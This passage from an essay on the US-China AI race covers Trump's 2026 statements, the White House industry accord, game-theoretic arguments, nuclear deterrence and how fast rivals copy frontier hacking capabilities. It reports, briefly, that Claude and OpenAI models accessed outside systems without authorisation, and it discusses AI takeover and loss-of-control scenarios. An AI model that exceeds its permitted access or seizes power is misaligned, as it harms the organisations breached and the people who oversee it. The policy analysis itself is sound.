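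The combination isn't necessarily inconsistent. A person might think a Chinese victory would be worse than a somewhat higher risk of accidents, which in the notation of the first section means *qD* is larger than *pL*. Or they might think the proposed rules would cause long delays and prevent little harm. Either position needs an estimate of how much danger the rules would remove, but the claim that China would win describes only the downside of the rules.

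### Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026

Trump's remarks about the danger changed a good deal between September and November. On 13 September he told reporters that he wouldn't downplay concerns about AI, though he expected "more good than bad" from it. He then said of the race, "Whoever wins AI – and we're leading by a lot. Whoever wins AI wins." When reporters asked that week whether he would support slowing down, he refused, citing China, according to The News International.

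The next day he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, according to ABC News. Calling the fears a hoax denies the danger, but a technology that needs a strong president to control it is presumably dangerous in some way.

In the same week, Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called for "decisive action" to slow development down. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official whom Huamani and Chan interviewed, suggested judging AI like airlines, which succeed when they arrive on time and haven't crashed for years. In Trump's slogan, the only way to lose is to come second, and nothing corresponds to a crash.

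The US and Chinese governments agreed to open a channel for AI incidents when Xi Jinping visited in late September. But within days Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

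He sounded more accommodating in November. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Both times he accepted that AI carries risks, but he didn't say that they include losing control of it. His opposition to robust regulation also ruled out most of what Altman and Amodei were asking for by then.

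In about two months, Trump went from thinking the danger was a hoax to accepting, to a limited extent, that it was real. His opposition to binding rules hardly changed, and he still opposed strong ones.

### The White House Accord

The accord of 29 September belongs to the same period. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes much of the text. It begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies that train and deploy frontier models should then set up four layers of control:

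1. Internal controls monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
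4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

Two weeks after calling an AI takeover a hoax, Trump signed a document stating that companies must monitor alignment and prevent their own models from hacking without authorisation. The clause about hacking followed disclosures by three of the signatories. Mascellino notes that Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

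None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may build the next one, so a company could comply in full and still race. The third layer resembles the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, but it covers only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are meant to do. Bank auditors, by contrast, work to accounting standards that the bank didn't write. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards for AI, so this gap may shrink.

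Enforcement is the larger gap. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day he signed it that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, at least one signatory already had people doing roughly what the second layer calls for, and its leaders overruled them. A board committee might have listened to them, but an outside body with legal power could have acted without the board's agreement.

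The accord allows for its measures to become "laws or regulations" one day. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and credited Trump's leadership. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

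### What the lead is for

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want America to get far enough ahead that it can give up some of its lead. Under deregulation, speed is the goal, so no lead is ever large enough to justify slowing down. In the notation of the previous section, Amodei wants to lower China's speed, *c*, so that America can lower its own, *u*. The Action Plan also aims to lower *c*, but to raise *u* as far as possible. The lead then grows faster, but nobody gets extra time to test a system before building its successor.

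Trump offered his claim that America is "leading by a lot" as a reason to keep going, whereas Amodei thinks a large lead would allow America to slow down.

The administration replies that rules would make America lose its lead. The Action Plan says the private sector must be free of red tape "to maintain global leadership", and American law doesn't bind Chinese labs. The plan also cites the worry that heavy regulation would favour large established companies, which can afford lawyers, over new firms that might make the next breakthrough. Schriver's fear of complacency leads to a similar argument, that a government that feels comfortably ahead might keep adding rules, each minor by itself, until it loses the lead.

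This reply is right that a burden on American companies shortens the lead if China carries on unaffected, but how much depends on the size of the burden. Suppose America is 12 months ahead and a testing requirement cuts its speed by a tenth, while China doesn't slow down. A year later America would still be almost 11 months ahead. A rule that halved American speed would cut the same lead to six months. The argument that rules would shrink the lead is therefore good against the second rule but weak against the first, and the administration has seldom said which kind of rule it means.

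Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed, calls the reply "a self-serving con". He sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails, so he isn't neutral, but two of his points are hard to dismiss. He cites an estimate that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, which suggests that America has some room to be careful. He also points out that the administration that warned of losing to China reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips there. Those sales raise *c*, which shortens the lead just as a safety rule would, but without making anything safer.

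The sales may have a commercial or diplomatic justification, such as the hope of keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips. But a government that makes this argument accepts that other goals can justify a shorter lead, so it can't reject a safety rule merely because the rule would also shorten the lead.

Trump's remark in November came close to accepting this. Read literally, guardrails that don't leave America far behind China could still leave it slightly behind, whereas Amodei's rule would keep America level or ahead. They still disagree about who should impose the guardrails. Amodei wants a law that can stop a company from training a model, while Trump has offered a promise that the company can break without penalty.

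## The opposing case: racing is against the racer's own interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is a mistake even for the country that races, because advocates of racing underrate the risks, overrate the prize and neglect the alternatives. Almost everyone who wants America to win the AI race assumes that winning would be good for America, which they dispute. They consider only the racing country's interests, and for much of their paper they grant that AGI is coming soon and would let its owner dominate everyone else.

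By the critics' definition, a country is racing if its decisions about advanced AI mainly serve the goal of reaching AGI first. It avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan fits this definition well. Amodei's plan of November 2026 fits only half of it, because he would slow American companies as well as Chinese ones, so some of the critics' arguments don't apply to it.

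### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race: a rival could overtake America, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers but not the third, because no earlier weapon could have taken control from its owners.

Advocates of racing say little about being overtaken, although nothing guarantees that America will win. Rendall and colleagues think AGI is quicker and easier to build if its developers ignore safety, so competitors who do so may finish first. This is a problem for the lead argument, which often assumes that China would be less careful. If that is true, a close race favours China, and America may be able to keep up only by becoming less careful too.

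Theft adds to this danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. An American crash programme would produce the research most worth stealing, so some of America's spending on getting ahead could help China catch up.

### How a race could lead to war

A race would speed up the development of military AI, which acts quickly and leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues fear that a government might eventually let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances that they won't, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision, and a weaker country that was losing ground might be tempted to copy it. AI could make calmer decisions than frightened generals, but it could also miss something that people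 grasp intuitively, or an enemy could trick it, and officials might trust it too much to notice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a hotline between leaders is less useful when there is hardly any time to call.

AI power is also hard to measure. Satellites can photograph bombers and missile silos but not AI capability, and even the best tests of that capability are imprecise. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already hacked its defences. Two governments could then both expect to win. Disagreement about who is stronger is a standard explanation of why wars happen, because a country that knows it is weaker usually has good reason to give way.

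An intelligence explosion could also put one country far ahead within months, and states have gone to war before to stop a rival they feared was about to become dominant. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. Either would remove the threat of retaliation that now protects nuclear powers from each other. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he thinks countermeasures could work even against a superintelligence.

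But a false fear can also start a war. A country that thinks its weapons might not survive an attack has to take ambiguous warnings seriously and keep those weapons ready to launch. It might also strike first. Katzke and Futerman think such a strike could be limited. China might use hackers or conventional missiles against American data centres and chip plants, betting that America wouldn't start a nuclear war over them. This smaller option could make an attack more likely.

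Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that any of this would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack may fail to stop the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine anyone bombing a nuclear-armed country over seemingly harmless computer research. The first reason has weakened, because the two presidents discussed AI in September 2026 and the UN Security Council held a meeting about its safety. The other two are stronger, but they would be weakest if one side could see that the other's intelligence explosion had begun, which is also when Aschenbrenner's plan depends most on China staying calm.

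### Losing control, and four other disasters

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or does comparable harm. They list five ways in which AI could cause one:

1. AGI with the wrong goals takes power from people.
2. A person or group with an obedient AGI uses it to dominate the world.
3. A country starts a war to keep a rival from getting AGI.
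4. Rapid advances in AI cause one disruption after another, until society can no longer recover.
5. Competition pushes people to hand more and more decisions to obedient AI systems, until nobody can take them back.

Solving alignment would remove only the first of these risks. Addressing the others also requires laws, treaties and institutions, and legislatures and diplomats can't work ten times faster just because AI does. If each risk had an independent 5% chance of happening, to take an arbitrary figure, the chance of at least one would be almost 23%. A country that won the race by building the first AGI safely could still suffer any of them later.

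Racing also makes safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable AI a developer can handle safely with the most capable AI it has built. Much safety research, such as testing AI systems for dangerous abilities or looking for hidden goals, helps find out when a developer is about to build AI more capable than it can handle safely. These warnings are of little use to a developer that can't stop because it is racing.

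If AI advances twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it, so they probably learn less about each. Aschenbrenner's plan is to slow down later and have AI do much of the research. That would make up for the lost time only if the leader devoted enough of its AI labour to safety, while competition pushed it to use that labour to stay ahead.

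### What a decisive advantage would imply

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' main assumption that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They think that if both claims are true, racing is more dangerous.

An AI advantage large enough to defeat any army in the world would probably have to come from a sudden leap. If AI improved gradually, other countries would keep up, or would see the danger early enough to interfere. But a leap is when people are most likely to lose control of AI, as Aschenbrenner himself warns. Losing control would also do the most harm then, because the system would be powerful enough to defeat any army.

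A government that understood this would not sit and watch a rival build one. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to go ahead without a serious risk of war:

- China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it wouldn't be racing and America would have no need to race.
- America might keep its project secret, which is unlikely when the data centres are so large and use so much electricity.
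- China might think it could still win, but then the race would be close and America would have no time to spare for safety.

A longer American lead gives China more reason to attack, which is a serious problem for the lead argument. Aschenbrenner's deal would come only once China knew it had lost, and an attack would make the most sense shortly before that, while China could still change the result.

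Katzke and Futerman add that a race would increase the danger to American democracy, because the project would have to be fast and secret. The public would have no say in the system's design, including whether it should refuse illegal orders, as a soldier should.

These arguments apply only to people who expect superintelligence to bring decisive power. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as earlier technologies did, can reject most of them, but also has less reason to race.

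### Arms race, suicide race or thin ice

*The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the usual reasoning for racing and then disputes it. According to that reasoning, America and China would both prefer that neither built superintelligence, but each also prefers to build it whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up worse off than if neither had, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

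Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs of this kind and change three of them. Each number represents how good an outcome is for one of two countries, and only the order of the numbers matters.

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

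In the middle column, racing is better whatever the other country does. The critics assign a lower value to a two-sided race because of its risks, and to racing alone because being first may not bring dominance. They assign a higher value to mutual restraint because cooperation reduces the dangers and has other benefits. A country then does best by matching what it expects the other to do, whether that is racing or holding back. Katzke and Futerman also conclude that this is a trust dilemma.

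This result depends heavily on raising the value of mutual restraint. If it had stayed at 3, a country facing a restrained rival would have been indifferent between holding back and racing. The result therefore depends on cooperation being feasible and quite valuable. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the payoffs may still favor racing too much, because human extinction could be much worse than losing to a rival.

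In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, described two responses to the fear that someone will build a machine that destroys humanity. People can hurry to build a powerful machine of their own that doesn't, or they can try to prevent anyone from building such machines. In a May 2023 essay for Time, she argued that AI is not a normal arms race because the winner may be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks Bob might sprint and would be less careful.

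Her essay also lists what the right choice depends on: how much a slower pace improves safety, how far one side's precautions protect everyone, how bad it is to come second, how much the danger grows when another competitor speeds up, and how the others respond. A country could have good reason to race under some answers but not others.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that people may be racing even if racing doesn't serve them. Chess champions could play chess at a tournament where all the prizes are for checkers, but they would be badly mistaken about how to win. She also imagines cities competing to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether there is treasure or an army inside. Seeing other cities do this would be a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse.

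The image of the cities separates behaviour from incentives very well, but each city seems to risk only its own destruction. An uncontrolled superintelligence in China could also destroy America, and that risk matters to the other side. The thin-ice image is more accurate because anyone who falls through takes the rest of the crowd with them.

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark (2024), a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, goes further and calls Amodei's entente a "suicide race". He means a race in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes, unlike an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. He expects this because he thinks people will build AGI before they know how to control it, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan.

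He proposes that countries go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, which people can control and use for specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. AGI would have to wait, like a drug without regulatory approval, until its makers could give a numerical guarantee of safety. He compares this guarantee to the one required for jet engines, which must have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. He thinks countries would adopt such rules out of self-interest, as they did for food and aircraft, and would lose little by waiting.

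Tegmark adds a plausible account of what America could do instead of racing, which many critics leave vague. But tools are hard to distinguish from AGI when many of the most useful systems are general-purpose. Another difficulty is that he defines a suicide race as one both sides lose if either finishes, which means American rules would protect Americans only if China had similar rules. He expects that China would adopt such rules for its own sake, and that the two countries would then press the rest of the world to follow.

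### An illustrative calculation

Some invented figures help to show where the two sides part. Suppose racing brings a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that if there is no catastrophe America has an 80% chance of being first. With restraint, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and America's chance of being first is 50%. Let an American win be worth 1, a catastrophe 0 and a rival's win *v*. The expected scores are

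racing: 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*) = 0.64 + 0.16*v*

restraint: 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*) = 0.475 + 0.475*v*.

Racing and restraint score equally when *v* is about 0.52. If a rival's win would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, say *v* = 0.1, racing scores 0.66 and restraint 0.52. If a rival's win would be a disappointment Americans could live with, say *v* = 0.8, racing scores 0.77 and restraint 0.86. People who agree on all the probabilities can therefore still disagree about whether to race.

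People have disagreed widely about *v*. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues quote from a paper on superintelligence, implies that *v* is below 0. The physicist Arthur Compton put it much higher. According to Katzke and Futerman, when he was asked about the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

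The result also depends on how likely racing is to end in catastrophe. Tegmark would put that probability far above 20%. Once it passes about 41%, restraint scores higher than racing even if a rival's win is as bad as a catastrophe.

The figures for restraint also contain an assumption about China. A 50% chance of being first suggests that America has slowed down while China has not, but a 5% chance of catastrophe is easier to believe if both have become careful. If both did slow down, America would keep much of its existing lead. Suppose its chance of being first were then 70%, with the chance of catastrophe still 5%. Restraint would score

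0.665 + 0.285*v*,

which beats racing for every *v* from 0 to 1. On these numbers, even someone who thought a Chinese victory was as bad as a catastrophe should prefer mutual restraint.

### If China carries on regardless

People who want an American lead reply that America can't choose mutual restraint by itself. If it stops and China continues, the danger remains and China is more likely to win. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered that America would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone.

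The reply is strong. If America holds back while China races, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 20% to 15%, restraint scores 0.425 + 0.425*v* and beats racing only if *v* is above about 0.81. Aschenbrenner would also reject the 20%, because he thinks a long enough lead makes racing safer. If the chance of catastrophe were 10% with racing and still 15% with restraint, racing would be better at every *v* from 0 to 1.

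Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quote the think tank in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and try to work out when a country should hold back even so. In their model, two countries each decide whether to race or pause. A country that pauses is less likely to win, but if it does, its superintelligence is safe. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of experts.

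In the harshest version they plot, the winner takes everything and both sides have a fairly good idea of what it takes to build superintelligence. Their formulas give two thresholds for equally matched countries. If *v*, on the scale used above, is higher than about 0.61, a country prefers to pause when its rival pauses. *v* must be higher than about 0.90 for it to prefer pausing while its rival races. Between the two thresholds, each country does best to copy the other, so the result depends on trust.

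A lead changes this. Suppose one country has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. It should pause even against a racing rival if *v* is above about 0.57, because it would still win 62% of the time. The country behind keeps racing unless *v* is above about 0.78. Between those figures, the leader pauses and the country behind races, a case that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". This partly supports Aschenbrenner and Amodei, since a lead lets a country be careful. But the leader's care can also encourage the country behind to take risks.

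These thresholds are only as reliable as the model's assumptions, one of which is that each country makes a single choice and can't respond to the other's. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute. Even so, the paper concedes that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited, though it expects them to improve as governments take loss of control more seriously.

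Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no country can be certain that its rival will race no matter what, partly because its own choices influence the rival's. They don't say what a country with that certainty should do. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a frightened country does race. America thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. America would be safer not building if it could get the 20% below 10%, through inspections or anything else that changed what China did.

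## Would being first bring lasting control?

Coming second in the race would be a disaster only if the winner could use superintelligence to overpower everyone else and then stay dominant. A country could gain a decisive advantage and still lose it within a few years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treats keeping the advantage as a separate step from gaining it, and calls it plausible that AI will reach a point after which the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely.

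### The Gulf War analogy

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence in *Situational Awareness* is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had had plenty of time to dig in. By his account, the American-led coalition barely matched them in men, tanks and artillery, though attacking prepared defences normally takes three to five times the defender's numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

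He expects superintelligence to pack a century of military progress into less than a decade. An army would go from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic jets and nuclear missiles a couple of years later. The link to the Gulf War is a simple multiplication:

technology gap = speed-up × lead.

If progress runs ten times faster than usual, a lead of two or three years amounts to 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which is about the technological lead the US-led coalition had when it defeated Iraq in 1991. A six-month lead amounts to only five years, and armies five years apart in technology are usually fairly well matched. A three-month lead would amount to 20 years only if progress ran 80 times faster than usual. Aschenbrenner still thinks a few months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because the first superintelligent systems might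 shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, before anyone had built much new hardware.

The multiplication gives the gap in what each side knows how to build, but the coalition won with weapons it had already built and trained with for years. James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, stresses the delay between knowing how to build a weapon and being able to use it in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. A country with a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories and has to make thousands of small production decisions, and then its armed forces have to learn to use the swarm.

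Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build the factories. He thinks the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year and produce billions of drones. But if two economies start at the same size, and one grows at 30% a year and the other at 3%, the faster one is about 60% larger after two years and ten times larger after ten. At that rate, a two-year lead wouldn't bring industrial dominance, so a quick victory would have to come from hacking or from a weapon that needs little manufacturing.

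Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that advocates of racing imagine a level of AI that would let a country dominate even a rival just one level behind. They cite work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that a lead in AI is unlikely to bring military dominance so quickly. Superintelligence could be an exception, but the Gulf War isn't evidence that it will be, because Iraq was decades behind the US in military technology.

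The Gulf War is also a poor example of lasting control. The coalition freed Kuwait and stopped, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another 12 years. The United States had an even larger technological advantage in Afghanistan, but the Taliban, who like Iraq had no nuclear weapons, returned to power there in 2021.

### Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear powers deter one another through second-strike capability, the ability to survive a nuclear attack and launch a devastating one in return. Nikita Lalwani said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that for as long as nuclear deterrence has existed, states have found it hard to impose their political preferences on nuclear-armed rivals.

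Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence so thoroughly that "it would simply be no contest." Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip into a rival country and sabotage its nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Fearon replies that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its bombs make it quite safe from invasion. An AI-powered economic boom in America wouldn't change that. America would need either a strike that destroyed nearly all of a rival's weapons or a near-perfect defence against the rest, and Fearon expects both to fail.

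An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment, using thousands of components that nobody could test together beforehand. The defender has cheap ways to make this harder:

- It can build decoys, and move its launchers according to coin flips that no computer can predict.
- It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks and use printed code tables. Even successful hacking would probably only disable the weapons for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy them.
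- It can get round missile defences with manoeuvring missiles or underwater drones, or by smuggling small bombs into the attacker's country in advance.

Some arithmetic shows how demanding the task is. Let *f* be the chance that a weapon survives the first strike, *g* the chance that a surviving weapon gets past the defences, and *N* the number of weapons. If the failures are independent, the chance that nothing gets through is

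(1 − *fg*)^*N*.

China has about 600 warheads. If each were a separate weapon and a strike destroyed 99% of them, about six would survive. If the attacker's defences then stopped 90% of the survivors, there would be a 45% chance that at least one got through. To lower that chance to 5%, the strike and defences together could let through only about one weapon in 12,000. Real failures would not be independent, since a hack of the command system might stop every launch at once and one faulty assumption by the attacker might save a fleet of submarines. That makes the odds harder for the attacker to know, which is a reason not to strike.

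*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues the opposite. It says that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware to a tenth. A country with better AI could then build what it needs for a disarming strike, while its rivals struggled to build countermeasures in time. The longer version, published by AI Frontiers under the same title, notes that mobile launchers are easy to destroy once the attacker knows their current position, and that a good missile defence allows for a less thorough first strike, since a lower *g* in the formula makes up for a higher *f*.

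This is a better argument than an appeal to unimaginable inventions, because it concerns how fast each side can build. Its weakness is that it assumes the rival can't also build cheaply. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post whose author expects superintelligence to transform warfare, estimates that America would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy one Hwasong-18, a North Korean long-range missile. It estimates that a modern missile with a faster boost would require many times that number. Even if costs fell tenfold, the defender would still pay far more than the attacker. The post also cites the Trump administration's estimate that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years to build. That would give a rival time to add warheads or sabotage the work.

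Its author concludes that nuclear weapons mainly buy time, and that a country needs its own AI to use that time. America could "probably not" overcome China's deterrent, because China has an AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia, which has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, would be more vulnerable in the long run, and the smaller nuclear powers more vulnerable still. If that is right, the advantage would be least decisive against China, the country the lead argument is about.

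Fearon admits one large exception. He isn't sure what anyone could do if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. Rendall and colleagues add that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a fair reason not to be confident in any particular countermeasure, but it is not a reason to expect an attack to succeed, and a president deciding whether to attack would need to be nearly certain that it would.

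Sarah Kreps's chapter in the RAND volume describes AGI as "cognitive infrastructure" rather than a secret weapon for whoever gets there first. In her view, it would be a system for forecasting how a blockade or sanctions would play out, which could stop leaders misreading each other. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have. A quick race in which both sides could see each other's progress might therefore be safer than a slow and secretive one.

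Kreps's argument relies on governments being able to observe test results and computing use, and she concedes that a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. Leaders who believed Aschenbrenner about how much the winner would gain would have a strong reason to hide their progress. Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, another contributor, expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners to stay ahead.

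### How long a breakthrough stays exclusive

Rivals can also wipe out an advantage by copying the technology behind it. Brundage writes that frontier companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their work. He therefore expects other countries to stay close behind America by default, limited mainly by how much computing power they have for running what they steal.

The best recent test of whether a lead lasts is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that in April 2026 it gave access only to selected organisations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* mentioned reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump that same month, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British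 government's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported that by June sceptics were pointing out that the two models were level on a range of hacking benchmarks.

Models that anyone can download took longer to catch up. In July AISI found that the best of them, which were Chinese, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts a later Chinese model near the top of the four-to-seven-month range.

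Other tests from the same summer seem to contradict this, but both kinds of result can be right, because when the best models improve very quickly, a model only a few months behind can score much lower. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged one of the Chinese models that AISI had tested "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American ones. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models.

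Moonshot then caught up with the spring's breakthrough. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5, a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one. So hacking ability that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release in April was free to download about seven months later.

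This is strong evidence against the idea that a company can make a major advance and have it to itself for years. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, partly because these tests cover models that companies have released. AISI notes that Mythos 5 isn't Anthropic's most capable model, and that results on hacking don't carry over to other abilities. Chinese developers also learn from the outputs of American models. A secret government project that sold no access would cut off those outputs, and rivals would have to rely on spying or their own research.

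A few months could also be worth far more in an intelligence explosion. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a British government estimate that AI's hacking capabilities were doubling every four months. If they double every *d* months, a leader who is *m* months ahead is

2^(*m*/*d*)

times as capable on that measure. With *m* = 7 and *d* = 4, the leader is a little over three times as capable. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lead stayed at seven, the leader would be 128 times as capable. Rivals could keep exactly as close in time as they did in 2026 and still be hopelessly outmatched.

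### "Then what?"

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen explains why it is hard to say what America should do with a one-year lead. A country that shows off its AGI proves that AGI is possible and reveals a good deal about how to build it. Gwern imagines Xi Jinping realising his mistake, declaring a national emergency and getting his own AGI a year later.

If America spends that year enjoying rapid growth, it will have started the race it wanted to win and will end up with a rival that also has AGI. To prevent this, it would have to use force or threats against a country that could destroy American cities. Gwern doesn't accept "ask the AGIs" as an answer, because the plans that would work are probably ones American leaders already refuse to carry out.

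The American nuclear monopoly ended in much this way, with the first Soviet test in August 1949. In the four years it lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year, while its spies collected American bomb designs. Preserving the monopoly would have required killing millions of people. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive nuclear strike, which Gwern says could in theory have kept America's supremacy but was never going to happen.

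*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, asks how well the atomic analogy fits superintelligence. It fits badly in one respect, because atomic bombs can't design better bombs. An AI that improves itself might let the leading country pull further ahead each month, and Amodei suggested in January 2025 that a temporary lead could become durable this way. But he and Aschenbrenner also want the leader to slow down for safety. Its lead wouldn't compound while it checked its systems, so following their advice would make the lead less likely to become permanent.

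Superintelligence might also offer gentler means of coercion than von Neumann had. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a leader in the race that quietly sabotages its rival's industry and research and demands one concession at a time, none worth a nuclear war. This is more believable than a disarming strike, but nobody can predict which demand the rival would go to war over. Aschenbrenner's answer to Gwern is the deal he would offer China from a position of strength, which assumes that the strength is real and that China believes it is.

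### Who would hold the power

Gwern also asks who the "you" that wins would be, and why anyone should expect that person to carry out the plan. With Mythos Preview it was a company, Anthropic, which chose the few dozen organisations that could use the model, including Amazon, Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and left out OpenAI. Anthropic had defensible reasons, but no voter or elected official made the choice. The same position would carry far more power with superintelligence, and a president who took over the project would inherit that power.

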